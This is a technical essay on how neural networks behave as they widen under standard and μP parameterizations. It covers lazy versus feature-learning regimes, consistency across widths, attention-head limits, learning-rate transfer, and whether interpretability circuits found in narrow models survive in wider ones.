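Whether a wide SP network becomes lazy depends on the loss, the optimizer, the learning rate and the layer:

| Training under SP | Later hidden layers | First hidden layer or embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, squared error, stable learning rate | become lazy | become lazy |
| SGD, cross-entropy, rate of order $1/n$ | become lazy | become lazy |
| SGD, cross-entropy, rate of order $n^{-1/2}$ | keep learning features | learn less, as $1/n$ |
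| Adam, cross-entropy, rate of order $1/n$ | keep learning features | learn less, as $1/n$ |

The claim is best supported for SGD with squared error, where theory and experiment agree on the $1/n$ limit, but it still depends on training with ordinary gradient descent. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, studied SP networks with squared error and random noise added throughout training. They proved a bound on the training loss that does not require the weights to stay near their starting point, and in their experiments the output's gradients moved away from their initial values.

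For a language model trained with Adam and cross-entropy, the claim is false for the attention and MLP matrices and partly true for the embeddings and normalization gains, whose own updates have less effect as the model widens. With trainable LayerNorm and a learning rate that falls only as $n^{-1/2}$, the effect of those updates shrinks more slowly. All these exponents come from SGD and Adam. Kosson and colleagues expect newer optimizers such as Muon, which control the update to a weight matrix as a whole, to behave differently.

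## What stays the same when a μP network is widened

Under μP, features change by about the same amount at every width, at least early in training. Networks of different widths could still learn different things, but the theory also predicts that a μP network's outputs, feature kernels and distribution of activations in each layer approach fixed limits as it gets wider. The theory doesn't specify how wide a network has to be to get close to these limits. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) measured this for image and text models of ordinary size in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*.

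### Agreement between networks of different widths

Nobody can train an infinitely wide transformer, so Vyas and colleagues compared finite networks with one another. They called a property consistent if its values stay within a small interval beyond some width. To test this, they checked whether the differences between successive widths shrank and whether narrower networks came steadily closer to the widest one. In the main experiments, the networks trained online, meaning that each example appeared only once or in a heavily altered form.

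| Task | Network | Training | Width at which loss curves nearly agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small synthetic images) | ResNet-18 | one pass | 128 |
| ImageNet (about 1 million larger photographs) | ResNet-18 | four passes, images altered at random | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia text) | 4-layer transformer | one pass | about 4,000 |
| C4 (web text) | GPT-2-style transformer | 2.5 billion tokens | agreement early in training only |

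All of these widths, counted in channels for the ResNets, are within the range people use. The largest GPT-3 model, for example, has a width of 12,288. The C4 experiment is the closest to ordinary language-model training but the least detailed, because Vyas and colleagues lacked the computing resources to analyze it further.

Equal losses are weak evidence that two networks learned the same thing, since they could make their errors on different inputs. So Vyas and colleagues tracked the logit for the correct answer on individual test images and hidden words. As width grew, these logits approached those of the widest network throughout training. Across many test examples, the typical distance from the widest network's logits also fell with width on CIFAR-5m, ImageNet and Wikitext-103.

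Vyas and colleagues then looked at the hidden layers. In the last block of the ResNets trained on CIFAR-5m, the preactivations followed a bell curve at initialization. Training shifted them and gave them a clearly different shape, which was almost the same at every large width. The feature kernels also agreed, even in their fine detail. In the transformers trained on Wikitext-103, the MLP feature kernels and the attention matrices, which contain the weight each token puts on every other token, both came closer to those of the widest model as width increased.

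These are mostly comparisons between averages. The feature kernel of a layer with $n$ units is

$$\Phi(x,x')=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(h_i(x))\,\phi(h_i(x')),$$

and the theory treats the units as independent draws from a common distribution. With enough draws, the average is close to its expected value, whichever units the network happens to contain. Two networks can therefore have the same kernel although no unit in one matches a particular unit in the other, and equal kernels do not imply equal circuits.

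Vyas and colleagues also found that μP networks of different widths had the same jumps in loss early in training on CIFAR-5m. These jumps from step to step occur when the learning rate is high and the batches are small. Under SP, the jumps differed between widths, and at some widths the loss exploded.

The convolutional networks that Vyas and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 under NTK parameterization did not agree across the same range of widths. Wider networks learned more slowly, and their kernels aligned less with the correct labels. Vyas and colleagues also trained SP transformers on Wikitext-103, but the learning rate was too high for the largest ones, whose loss stayed flat. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much well-tuned SP transformers would differ.

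### Longer training, harder tasks and repeated data

On ImageNet and the two text datasets, networks of different widths had nearly the same loss at first. The narrowest ones then fell behind, followed by somewhat wider ones. The width needed to approximate the infinite-width limit therefore grows with training time and task difficulty.

A small error in the kernel can produce this pattern. Suppose one part of a network's error shrinks as $e^{-t}$ at infinite width, where $t$ is training time, and as $e^{-(1-10/n)t}$ at width $n$. At $t=10$, the error at width 100 is 2.7 times that of the infinitely wide network. At width 1,000, the error is only 11% larger than in the infinitely wide network at $t=10$, and the ratio doesn't reach 2.7 until $t=100$. In this example, a network that is ten times wider follows the limit for ten times as long.

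The numbers are invented, but Vyas and colleagues describe the same mechanism: a correction of order $1/n$ to the average kernel accumulates over training. They also found that this simple correction could not account for the differences late in training. After two passes through ImageNet and one through Wikitext-103, they fitted the training loss at width $n$ with

$$\text{loss}(n)=C\,n^{-\beta}+D.$$

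The fits had $R^2$ above 0.99. Theories that treat finite width as a small correction to the limit predict $\beta=1$ for every task, but the fitted values differed between tasks and were far from 1.

Differences between successive widths can shrink without the loss approaching any limit, just as the sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ keeps growing although each term is smaller than the last. A good fit to a power law that levels off at $D$ suggests that a limit exists, but this is an extrapolation from a few finite widths.

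Training repeatedly on the same examples caused further differences between widths. When Vyas and colleagues made many passes through 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m, the training loss kept changing as width grew, even among the widest networks. These losses were close to zero, so they compared them on a logarithmic scale, which makes tiny differences look large. The differences in loss on new images did shrink as width grew. Consistency was worse on a set of 50,000 images with half the labels noisy, where networks of different widths overfitted to clearly different degrees. When the researchers trained a modern convolutional network on ImageNet in the usual way, with many passes, the loss curves for different widths separated dramatically after about five passes.

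All these comparisons hold the amount of training fixed as width grows. Developers usually train larger models on more data, and Vyas and colleagues warn that their results do not cover a limit in which training time grows with width.

### Seed variance and the bias of narrower width

A narrow network can differ from a very wide one for two reasons. Its random seed, which determines the initial weights, may have given it an unusual starting point, or narrow networks may differ from wide ones even when averaged over many seeds.

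To separate the two, train many networks of width $n$ on the same data in the same order, each with a different seed, and average their outputs. Let $\bar f_n(x)$ be this average. For squared error, the expected loss of a single network on an example with the correct answer $y$ is

$$\mathbb E\big[(f_n(x)-y)^2\big]=\big(\bar f_n(x)-y\big)^2+\mathbb E\big[(f_n(x)-\bar f_n(x))^2\big].$$

The last term is the seed variance, which averaging over many networks removes. Vyas and colleagues use "bias of narrower width" for the gap that remains between the averaged network and an infinitely wide one.

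Early in training, seed variance falls as $1/n$, so averaging four networks of width 1,000 reduces it about as much as using one network of width 4,000. Vyas and colleagues found that the single wide network still performed better, because narrower networks also have a bias that averaging doesn't remove. On ImageNet, averaging three networks gave most of the possible benefit, and the remaining bias was much larger than the original variance. The bias was larger on harder tasks.

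They traced the bias to its source in a lazy three-layer network that learned a quadratic function of five inputs. In lazy training, each component of the error shrinks independently, so the loss over time is

$$\mathcal L(t)=\sum_k c_k^2\,e^{-2\lambda_k t},$$

where $\lambda_k$ is an eigenvalue of the average kernel and $c_k$ is the size of the target function along the corresponding eigenfunction. The eigenvalues were nearly the same at every width. The eigenfunctions were different, and at smaller widths more of the target lay along those with small eigenvalues, which the network learns slowly.

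For example, a target might have a fast component with $\lambda=1$ and a slow one with $\lambda=0.1$, where the slow component makes up 10% of the target in a wide network and 20% in a narrow one. At $t=5$, the fast component is nearly gone, so the narrow network's loss is twice the wide one's. Averaging over seeds doesn't remove this gap, because the narrow networks' average kernel is less suited to the task. Vyas and colleagues found the same pattern in the kernels of their trained ResNets, which suggests that the explanation isn't limited to lazy networks.

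Comparing one narrow model with one wide model mixes the effect of width with chance differences between training runs. Training several seeds at each width shows how much of the difference is due to chance. Any difference left over could be a real effect of width, and more seeds will not remove it.

### Richer networks get close to their limit sooner

The width a network needs also depends on its richness $\gamma_0$. Atanasov and colleagues trained μP networks of several widths at different values of $\gamma_0$. The loss curves for different widths were closer together in rich networks than in lazy ones, including convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-5m. In Vyas and colleagues' lazy experiments, stronger feature learning also reduced the bias caused by narrower width.

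A plausible reason is that a lazy network has to rely on its initial kernel, which is noisy when there are few units. A rich network can replace its random initial features with ones learned from the data, so its initialization matters less.

These results support using small models trained in the rich regime as stand-ins for larger ones, but they cover only loss curves. Two rich networks could reach the same loss at the same point in training through different computations. Transformers are a particularly clear example.

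### Two ways to widen a transformer

The residual stream of a standard transformer has width $n=Hm$, where $H$ is the number of attention heads in a layer and $m$ is the number of dimensions in each head. A model of width 256 might have 8 heads with 32 dimensions each. To make it 64 times as wide, with a width of 16,384, we can either give each of the 8 heads 2,048 dimensions or use 512 heads with 32 dimensions each.

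Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, worked out what happens in each case. A head decides where to attend by comparing a query vector $q$, computed from the current token, with a key vector $k$ for each token it could attend to. The score for a pair of tokens is

$$A=\frac{k\cdot q}{m^{\alpha}}.$$

A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. Ordinary transformers use $\alpha=\tfrac12$. At initialization, keys and queries are unrelated, so their inner product has size $\sqrt m$, and dividing by $\sqrt m$ gives scores of order one. μP uses $\alpha=1$ because training can align keys with queries and make their inner product as large as order $m$.

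If we increase the dimension $m$ of each head under μP while keeping the number of heads fixed, the initial attention scores shrink as $m^{-1/2}$, from about 0.18 at 32 dimensions to about 0.02 at 2,048. In the limit, all scores start at zero, so every head initially attends equally to all available tokens. The other quantities that determine how a head learns, such as the inner products between its keys for different tokens, are averages over its $m$ dimensions. These averages also approach the same values in every head. At each training step, every head in a layer therefore receives the same change to its scores.

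Bordelon and colleagues show that, in this limit, all heads in a layer have the same attention pattern throughout training with SGD, so the layer effectively computes what a single head would. A model could still combine two heads in different layers, as the induction circuit does, but two heads in the same layer could not attend to different places, such as the previous token and the start of the text.

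They tested the prediction on vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. After 2,500 training steps on CIFAR-5M, they measured how much the attention variables varied across heads. With $\alpha=1$, this variance fell as $1/m^2$, so doubling the head dimension cut it to about a quarter. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, it did not fall as the head dimension grew.

The usual scaling therefore preserves differences between heads at the sizes they tested, but it has no stable infinite limit of this kind. Bordelon and colleagues show that with $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the gradients eventually blow up under SGD as $m$ grows, even with a lower learning rate for keys and queries to compensate for their alignment; only $\alpha=1$ avoids this.

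The theory also holds the number of training steps fixed while $m$ grows, but training might amplify small initial differences between heads. If a difference of 0.02 doubled every 1,000 steps, it would reach order one in fewer than 6,000 steps. So the result doesn't rule out specialized heads in a large but finite model that is trained for a long time.

Adding depth can have an even stronger effect. If the head dimension and the number of layers both go to infinity, and each layer's contribution to the residual stream is scaled by one over the square root of the depth, the attention scores stay at zero throughout training, so every head averages equally over the available tokens. The features in the residual stream still change, so measuring feature learning there would not reveal that the attention scores had stayed at zero.

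### What happens with many heads

Adding more heads of a fixed size $m$ leads to a different limit. Each head still depends on its own random initialization, because its averages are over only $m$ dimensions and stay noisy. Bordelon and colleagues show that, as the number of heads $H$ grows, the heads in a layer behave like independent draws from a common distribution, which changes during training and can include heads that attend in very different ways. The residual stream depends on averages over all the heads, so its feature kernels and the model's outputs still become deterministic. The result holds for both $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and $\alpha=1$.

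Under this picture, widening a model is like taking a larger sample of heads. Suppose 5% of the heads in the distribution play a certain role. If we treat heads as independent even in a small model, a layer with 8 heads has a 66% chance of containing none that play this role. A layer with 128 heads would contain about six on average and would almost certainly have at least one. A narrow model could therefore lack a type of head that the wide model has, even though both draw their heads from the same distribution. Because the residual stream depends on an average over the $H$ heads, removing one typical head has an effect of order $1/H$, which makes individual heads harder to detect in wider models.

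Small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-5M had lower losses and varied less between seeds when they had more heads. Early in training, the squared distance between a model's logits and the estimated limit fell as $1/H$, where $H$ is the number of heads. After further training, it fell more slowly with $H$, much like the late deviations Vyas and colleagues had found.

Bordelon and colleagues also trained small language models on C4 for 10,000 steps with Adam. They started from four layers with 8 heads of 8 dimensions each and increased one quantity at a time. More heads improved the loss under both attention scalings. Larger heads also helped under both, but considerably more with $\alpha=\tfrac12$, as expected if it is useful for heads to differ. After training, the feature kernels of the residual stream were almost identical under the two scalings, apart from a slight difference for large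 heads. This suggests that residual-stream kernels can agree while the attention heads behave differently, although the language models were weak and Bordelon and colleagues have only rough scaling arguments for Adam.

### Reading the matching attention matrices

Vyas and colleagues kept the number of heads fixed in their μP transformers, so a wider model had larger heads. The theory predicts that heads become copies of one another when a model is widened this way, and Bordelon and colleagues regard the matching attention matrices as consistent with their result.

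The match could mean that each specialized head in the narrow model had a counterpart in the wide one, or that the heads within each model had become so similar that there was little specialization left to compare. Matching matrices are consistent with both readings, so distinguishing them would also require measuring how much the heads within each model differ. The prediction of identical heads may not apply fully to these models, since Vyas and colleagues trained their main Wikitext-103 models with Adam and the exact theory covers only SGD.

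Vyas and colleagues suggest that infinite-width theory may help explain the emergence of induction heads. That is possible, but the right limit to use depends on how the models are widened. Haas and colleagues, for example, widened their GPT models by adding heads of a fixed size. The many-heads limit describes such models better, and it predicts a stable distribution of heads rather than the same attention matrix in every head.

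### A learning rate can transfer when the heads do not

A narrow μP model and a wide one share nearly the same best learning rate, but this doesn't show that they learn in the same way. Bordelon and colleagues increased the head dimension in vision transformers with 16 heads, under both attention scalings, and looked for the best learning rate at each size. Under both scalings, the best learning rate stayed about the same across sizes, even though the heads became increasingly alike under one and remained diverse under the other.

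Learning-rate transfer doesn't show that two models are equally rich, either. Atanasov and colleagues found that the best learning rate was nearly the same across widths at each value of $\gamma_0$ they tested, in both lazy and rich networks. The best learning rate can be stable even when the features change less and less as the network widens, as in the earlier two-layer example in NTK parameterization, where it is about 1 for a single step at any large width.

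### Why learning rates transfer

The simplest case is a two-layer linear network with a single training example. In μP, its output is $f=\tfrac1n\sum_i v_iu_i$ for the input $x=1$. Define $K=\tfrac1n\sum_i(u_i^2+v_i^2)$ and let $e=f-y$ be the error. One training step then gives

$$f\leftarrow f-\eta eK+\eta^2e^2f,\qquad K\leftarrow K-4\eta ef+\eta^2e^2K.$$

Width doesn't appear in either equation. It affects training only through the random initial values of $f$ and $K$, which approach 0 and 2 as the network gets wider. If two networks of different widths start with the same $f$ and $K$, they have the same loss at every step for any given $\eta$, so they also have the same best $\eta$. *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) contains a similar calculation for two-layer linear networks.

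Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under $\mu$P*, gave the first proof of learning rate transfer for deeper networks. The proof covers linear networks with $L$ trained matrices between fixed input and output layers, which learn by gradient descent on squared error. Hayou says the learning rate transfers if its best value converges to a positive constant as width grows.

After one step, the output is a polynomial in $\eta$. Hayou showed that under μP, the coefficient of $\eta$ approaches a fixed value, while the coefficients of $\eta^2$ and higher powers vanish. For a single example with target $y$ and a suitably normalized input, the output approaches $\eta Ly$, so the best learning rate approaches $1/L$, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$. After several steps, the coefficients of the higher powers no longer vanish, but the loss still converges to a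 fixed function of $\eta$. If this function has a single lowest point, the best learning rate converges to it, though the proof does not give a rate of convergence.

Under SP, the best learning rate goes to zero. Hayou also claims that it grows without bound under NTK parameterization, but he gives only a short informal argument, and the claim conflicts with the two-layer calculation above. The same calculation for his own network also gives a finite value when there is one training example.

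In Hayou's experiments, the learning rate also transferred in ReLU networks trained with Adam, a case the proof does not cover. As training went on, a wider range of learning rates gave nearly the best loss, until choosing the right order of magnitude was enough. Transfer late in training is therefore easier to achieve than it may seem.

A general explanation is still missing. *Super Consistency* also showed empirically that the sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction, stays similar across widths under μP. Too much curvature makes a high learning rate unstable, but it is unclear how sharpness determines the best rate. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) describes a proof in generic settings as an open question. It also notes that small width-dependent terms can accumulate over long training and affect the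 best learning rate. Kosson and colleagues found that weight decay also plays a large part over full training runs.

### Fast transfer and what wide models learn later

The best learning rate could converge too slowly with width for transfer to be useful. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) therefore compare two quantities. Let $a_n$ be the gap between the best possible loss at width $n$ and at infinite width. Let $c_n$ be the extra loss from training an infinitely wide network with the best learning rate for width $n$ instead of its own. Ghosh and colleagues call transfer fast if $c_n$ shrinks faster than $a_n$ as $n$ grows.

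Near its lowest point, the loss is roughly a quadratic function of the learning rate, so $c_n$ is proportional to the square of the error in the learning rate. For example, if this error and $a_n$ both fall as $n^{-1/2}$, a network that is 16 times wider has a loss gap $a_n$ that is 4 times smaller, while the extra loss $c_n$ from using its learning rate at infinite width is 16 times smaller, so transfer is fast. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, once the computing budget is big enough, fast transfer is also what makes tuning a small model take less compute than tuning the large one directly.

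μP does not guarantee it. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with μP and Adam on an artificial task in which the answer depended on a few directions in the input. The best learning rate stayed the same up to width 8,192 and then shifted abruptly, so the value from the narrower networks was clearly too far off for wider ones.

To explain why transfer is usually fast in practice, Ghosh and colleagues split a network's training progress into two parts. The first part comes from the few directions in each weight matrix along which the update at each step reduces the loss the most. In Llama-style transformers, these directions accounted for most of the improvement, and their contribution was almost the same at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider models, especially late in training. Ghosh and colleagues conjecture that the first part determines the best learning rate,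 and that the second lowers the loss further without changing that rate much. The split was less clear with the Muon optimizer, whose progress was spread over many more directions.

Such a split does not fully explain fast learning rate transfer. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) shows that an exact version of the split exists in simple linear networks both when transfer is fast and in a case where transfer is not fast for any fixed number of steps. The split still supports the broader idea that width can change the loss while barely affecting the choice of learning rate.

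Ghosh and colleagues also found that the part that was stable across widths mostly reduced the loss on easy examples, while the part that grew with width mostly reduced it on hard ones. If this holds more generally, a narrow model can provide the right learning rate for a wide model that handles cases the narrow one cannot. Circuits for common, easy patterns would then be the most likely to appear at both widths, and a circuit the wide model uses for hard examples may have no counterpart in the narrow one.

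## What counts as the same circuit at two widths

Suppose a researcher finds an induction circuit in a model of width 256 and wants to find the same circuit in one of width 16,384. The wide model has its own random initial weights and many more neurons and heads, and none of its parts are built to correspond to particular parts of the narrow model. The researcher therefore has to decide what would count as a match before searching.

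### Four levels of sameness

| Level | Two models match if | Example for induction |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | they give nearly the same logits on every input | both predict the token that followed last time |
| Feature kernel | corresponding layers treat the same pairs of inputs as similar | in both, tokens that follow the same word become more alike after an early layer |
| Algorithm | they go through the same intermediate steps | both add information about the previous token to each token, then search for a match and copy |
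| Components | individual heads or neurons in one have counterparts in the other | each has one head for the first step and one for the second |

A match at one level does not guarantee a match at another. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) analyzes this for outputs and representations in two-layer linear networks, $f(x)=W_2W_1x$. Replacing $W_1$ by $GW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2G^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $G$, preserves the outputs but generally changes the feature kernel. Changing only $W_2$ changes the outputs but leaves the kernel the same.

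Braun and colleagues also found that robustness to noise in the weights forces a network to use a representation suited to its task, while low error on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. A single linear unit, $f(x)=a\,w\,x$, shows why. It computes the same function with $a=10$ and $w=0.1$ as with $a=w=1$. But if each weight is off by a random amount of about 0.01, the output at $x=1$ is off by about 0.1 in the first case and only 0.014 in the second. In larger linear networks, requiring robustness to weight noise rules out most choices of $G$ but still allows rotations, because a rotation does not change the overall size of the weights.

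### Rotating two hidden units

Take a layer with two units and two possible inputs, A and B. On A the activations are $(1,0)$, and on B they are $(0,1)$, so unit 1 detects A and unit 2 detects B. Now rotate both activation vectors by 45 degrees:

$$A:\ (0.71,\ 0.71),\qquad B:\ (-0.71,\ 0.71).$$

The vectors still have length one and an inner product of zero, so the feature kernel is unchanged. But unit 2 now responds equally to both inputs, and unit 1's responses to them differ only in sign.

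Suppose the next layer has to output 1 for A and 0 for B. The original network can do this with output weights $(1,0)$, and the rotated one with $(0.71,\,0.71)$. Removing a unit then has different effects:

| | Original: output on A, B | Rotated: output on A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Both units present | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Without unit 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Without unit 2 | 1, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 |

A researcher who removes one unit at a time would conclude that the circuit is unit 1 in the original network and both units in the rotated one.

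Not every layer can rotate freely, because a ReLU unit, for instance, cannot have an activation of −0.71. But the layers of a transformer read from the residual stream and write to it through matrices. If we ignore the gains in the normalization layers, we could rotate the whole stream and adjust these matrices without changing any output. Rotating a head's queries and keys together also leaves the attention scores unchanged.

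If two layers have the same kernel, their activations differ only by a rotation, once we rescale for width and pad the shorter vectors with zeros. Linear maps can therefore read the same information from both layers, but the kernel doesn't show which units carry that information or whether later layers use it.

### A distribution of neurons

The μP limit fixes the kernel and also the distribution of a layer's units, which determines the share of units that respond strongly to a given input. It doesn't fix the individual units, so neuron 37 of a narrow network has no counterpart in a wide one, just as the 37th person in one opinion poll has no counterpart in another.

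The closest thing to a counterpart in a wider network is a group of neurons with the same role. If 10 of 256 neurons have a certain role in the narrow network, we would expect about 640 of 16,384 to have it in the wide one. A count of 10 has a standard error of about 3, so the plausible range is roughly 450 to 830. To reproduce the effect of removing the 10 neurons, a researcher would have to remove the whole group from the wide network.

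In the limit, each of a layer's $n$ neurons contributes only about $1/n$ of the output. So if a single neuron in a narrow model has a large effect on the output, either many neurons share its role in the wide model or the narrow model is still far from the limit.

### Whether a lazy network has circuits

The usual answer is no, because a lazy network's features are random and fixed. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how two-layer networks learn features when their initial weights are very small. At first, every unit is too small to affect the output. Each one turns towards a direction that correlates with the remaining error, and the first to grow large enough takes on part of the task, which makes the loss drop suddenly. The process then repeats with the error that is left. In such a network, unlike in a lazy one, we can identify which unit acquired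 a feature and when.

In a wide lazy network, no small group of units acquires a role during training, because every unit responds to inputs almost as it did before. A lazy transformer also can't form new attention patterns, because its attention scores stay near their initial values.

*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) argues that this answer relies too much on single neurons. It defines features through the inner products between a layer's activations on different inputs. It shows that these inner products change during lazy training and that the NTK determines how.

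However, St-Arnaud and colleagues do not divide the inner products by width. In a layer of $n$ units that each change by about $n^{-1/2}$, the inner product changes by an amount of order one, but is itself of order $n$. At width 10,000, the relative change is roughly one part in 10,000. The feature kernel is the inner product divided by width, so it stays fixed in the limit, as Yang and Hu proved. St-Arnaud and colleagues also keep the last hidden layer finite while the other layers become infinitely wide, and in a finite layer even the changes in single units do not vanish.

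The small changes add up to what a lazy network learns. But each unit in a two-layer network moves in proportion to its own output weight, so the combined change points largely along the output weight vector. The layer therefore mainly gains part of the final answer, rather than the intermediate results that a circuit would need for its later steps.

St-Arnaud and colleagues also trained ReLU networks on part of text8, the Wikipedia text that Yang and Hu used for their word embeddings. The vector of changes in the last hidden layer had length 4.9 at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000. In a lazy network, this length should stay about constant as width grows, while the changes in single units shrink. Here the largest change in a single unit also grew, from about 0.10 to 0.14, so the experiment doesn't show that the layer changed in the lazy way.

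They also object to Yang and Hu's experiment, in which lazy embeddings scored zero on word analogies. That network had one hidden layer and a separate input for each word, so the initial embeddings of different words were unrelated. With a second hidden layer and ReLU units, the embeddings would be correlated from the start. But according to the formula St-Arnaud and colleagues use, this correlation is the same for every pair of different words ($1/\pi\approx0.32$ at infinite width), so it can't help the network tell that "king" is closer to "queen" than to "spoon".

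### Interpretable eigenvectors of the NTK

*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) looks for features in the kernel itself. For each output, the NTK of a trained network on $N$ inputs is an $N\times N$ matrix. Each of its eigenvectors assigns one number to every input, as a feature does, so researchers can compare the leading eigenvectors with known features.

One network with 512 hidden units learned to add two numbers modulo 29. Networks like this are known to represent the numbers as waves of different frequencies. The largest eigenvalues formed two blocks of 56. The eigenvectors in the first block spanned almost the same space as the waves in the two input numbers, and those in the second block matched the waves in their sum and difference.

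Lin then applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google, using 1,024 short passages from simple stories. The task was to identify the part of speech and other grammatical properties of the model's predicted next word. The best NTK eigenvectors did better than the main directions of variation in the activations for all eight parts of speech and for five of the six other properties. For nouns, the best eigenvectors scored 0.994 and the activation directions scored 0.964, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

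This result is about networks that have already learned features, since Lin states that none of the models were in the lazy regime. But the addition network gives a hint about lazy networks, because its first block of eigenvectors matched the input waves before any training. At initialization, the first layer's part of the kernel is nonzero only for pairs of examples that share an input number, and this pattern alone is enough to produce waves. A lazy network would therefore have the same block. The match with the sum of the two numbers, which the network needs for the answer, was weak at first and grew as the network began to generalize.

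Interpretable eigenvectors in a lazy network could therefore reflect the architecture and the data rather than structure learned in training. Even in a feature-learning network, an eigenvector is only a candidate feature. Lin did not test whether changing these directions changes a model's behaviour. An eigenvector also does not identify which components form a circuit.

### The argument for survival

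The case for expecting a narrow model's circuit in a wide model rests on five premises:

1. Both models follow a scaling rule with a feature-learning limit.
2. The narrow model is already close to that limit.
3. The models train on matched data for a matched length of time.
4. The circuit is visible in quantities that converge as width grows.
5. The extra width does not make another solution available.

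If all five hold, the wide model should use the same algorithm, though with different components.

Many models violate the first premise as stated, because their developers trained them under SP or a variant of it. The argument requires both models to approach the same limit, so they must both learn features, have the same richness, and gain width in the same way, either through larger heads or more of them. The reply that, with Adam, the attention and MLP matrices keep learning features under SP as well addresses only the first of these requirements.

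Showing that the narrow model is close to the limit is harder, because the width required grows with training time and task difficulty. A circuit that forms late or handles hard cases is therefore the least likely to carry over. Vyas and colleagues report that wide networks still learn qualitatively similar features after their losses diverge. This is encouraging, since an algorithm is a qualitative description, but they examined kernels and attention matrices rather than circuits. A more direct check is to train models at several widths, such as 256, 512 and 1,024, and see whether the circuit's measured effect stops changing as width increases.

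### Data that grows with width

In the μP limit, both models see the same examples, but developers tend to increase the data in proportion to the number of parameters. Making a transformer 4 times as wide at fixed depth gives its attention and MLP matrices about 16 times as many parameters, so it would train on about 16 times as much text. Limits in which width and data grow together describe this case better.

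Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, studied a student network that learns from the outputs of a teacher with the same architecture. In the limit they considered, the width grows in proportion to the input dimension, and the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The hidden units of an optimally trained student start to match the teacher's only when there are enough examples per parameter. This transition happens in early layers before later ones, and at different points for different neurons.

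The same dataset can therefore be enough for a narrow network but too small for a wide one. If the width and the number of inputs both double, the network has four times as many parameters and a quarter as many examples per parameter. The wide network may then fall below a threshold that the narrow one had passed. However, the theory uses output weights of standard size, so it does not carry over directly to μP. It also describes the best result that the data allow, not how training reaches it. In experiments, training algorithms could get stuck in worse solutions.

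Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, give a reason for more optimism about models that train on more data. Their teacher has one hidden layer with $k$ units, or features, and feature $i$ has an output weight $v_i$. The weights fall off as $i^{-\beta}$, so a few features matter a lot and many matter a little. With $N$ noisy examples and $d$ inputs, a student can recover feature $i$ only if

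$$\frac{N}{d}\cdot\frac{v_i^2}{\Delta+\varepsilon}$$

exceeds a fixed threshold, where $\Delta$ is the variance of the noise and $\varepsilon$ is the student's remaining error. As the data grow, the features become learnable one after another, the most important first, and each appears in a sudden jump. Until all $k$ are learnable, their number grows as $(N/d)^{1/(2\beta)}$. For $\beta=1$, four times as much data allows a student to learn twice as many features.

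A feature that is learnable from a small dataset remains learnable from a larger one, so in this setting a wide model with more data should gain features without losing those of the narrow model. Extra width without extra data can make a model worse. Nguyen and Barbier used Adam to train students on a teacher with 100 features, and students much wider than the number of learnable features had higher errors on new data because their spare units fitted noise. The theory relies on a heuristic derivation, which they checked numerically, and it leaves out interactions between features. Circuits consist largely of such interactions, so a model trained on more data could still combine the same features differently.

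### Circuits in quantities that converge

The quantities that converge describe a layer as a whole, but researchers usually find a circuit by removing individual heads or neurons. These removals can have different effects in two networks with the same outputs and kernel, as in the rotation example.

Researchers can instead describe the circuit using quantities that do converge. In the induction circuit, the early head should make the representations of two different words more similar when both follow "cat", and the residual stream's feature kernel would show this regardless of which head caused it. In a model with many heads, researchers could also measure the share that attend to the previous token. Neither measurement establishes the algorithm, because a later layer might not use the information about the previous token. Researchers would still have to remove that information from the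 residual stream, or remove all the heads that attend to the previous token, and check that the prediction fails.

### Room for another solution

A wide model may be able to represent features that a narrow one has to leave out. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, demonstrated this in a toy model of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their vectors overlap. The model receives a list $x$ of $F$ feature values, most of them zero. It compresses the list into $m$ dimensions and tries to reconstruct it:

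$$h=Wx,\qquad y=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the vector for one feature, and the width is $m$. Guo and colleagues used 10,000 features, of which 50 were active at a time on average. All the features were equally important and frequent, but narrow models represented only some of them. Those features had vectors of substantial length, and the rest had vectors close to zero. As the width increased, the models represented more features, until at a critical width they represented all of them.

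The critical width comes from comparing two costs. Ignoring a feature costs about $E/F$ in reconstruction error, where $E$ is the average number of active features, and this doesn't depend on the width. Representing it causes interference with the other features, at a cost of about $\frac{E^2}{mF}\log\frac{F}{E}$ when all features have vectors. The two are comparable when

$$m\sim E\log\frac{F}{E}.$$

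With $E=50$ and $F=10{,}000$, the right-hand side is about 265, and the critical width is that value times a constant of order one. Models on both sides of the transition use superposition, since even the narrow ones represented more features than they had dimensions.

A narrow model might have no vector for a feature that some behaviour needs, and so handle that behaviour with a rough substitute. A wide model could represent the feature and use a different circuit. It might also not need some of the narrow model's machinery, such as a mechanism that filters out interference between features. When there are many more features than dimensions, two unit feature vectors in a model of width $m$ typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt m$, which is 1/16 at width 256 and 1/128 at width 16,384, so the mechanism would have much less interference to remove in the wide model.

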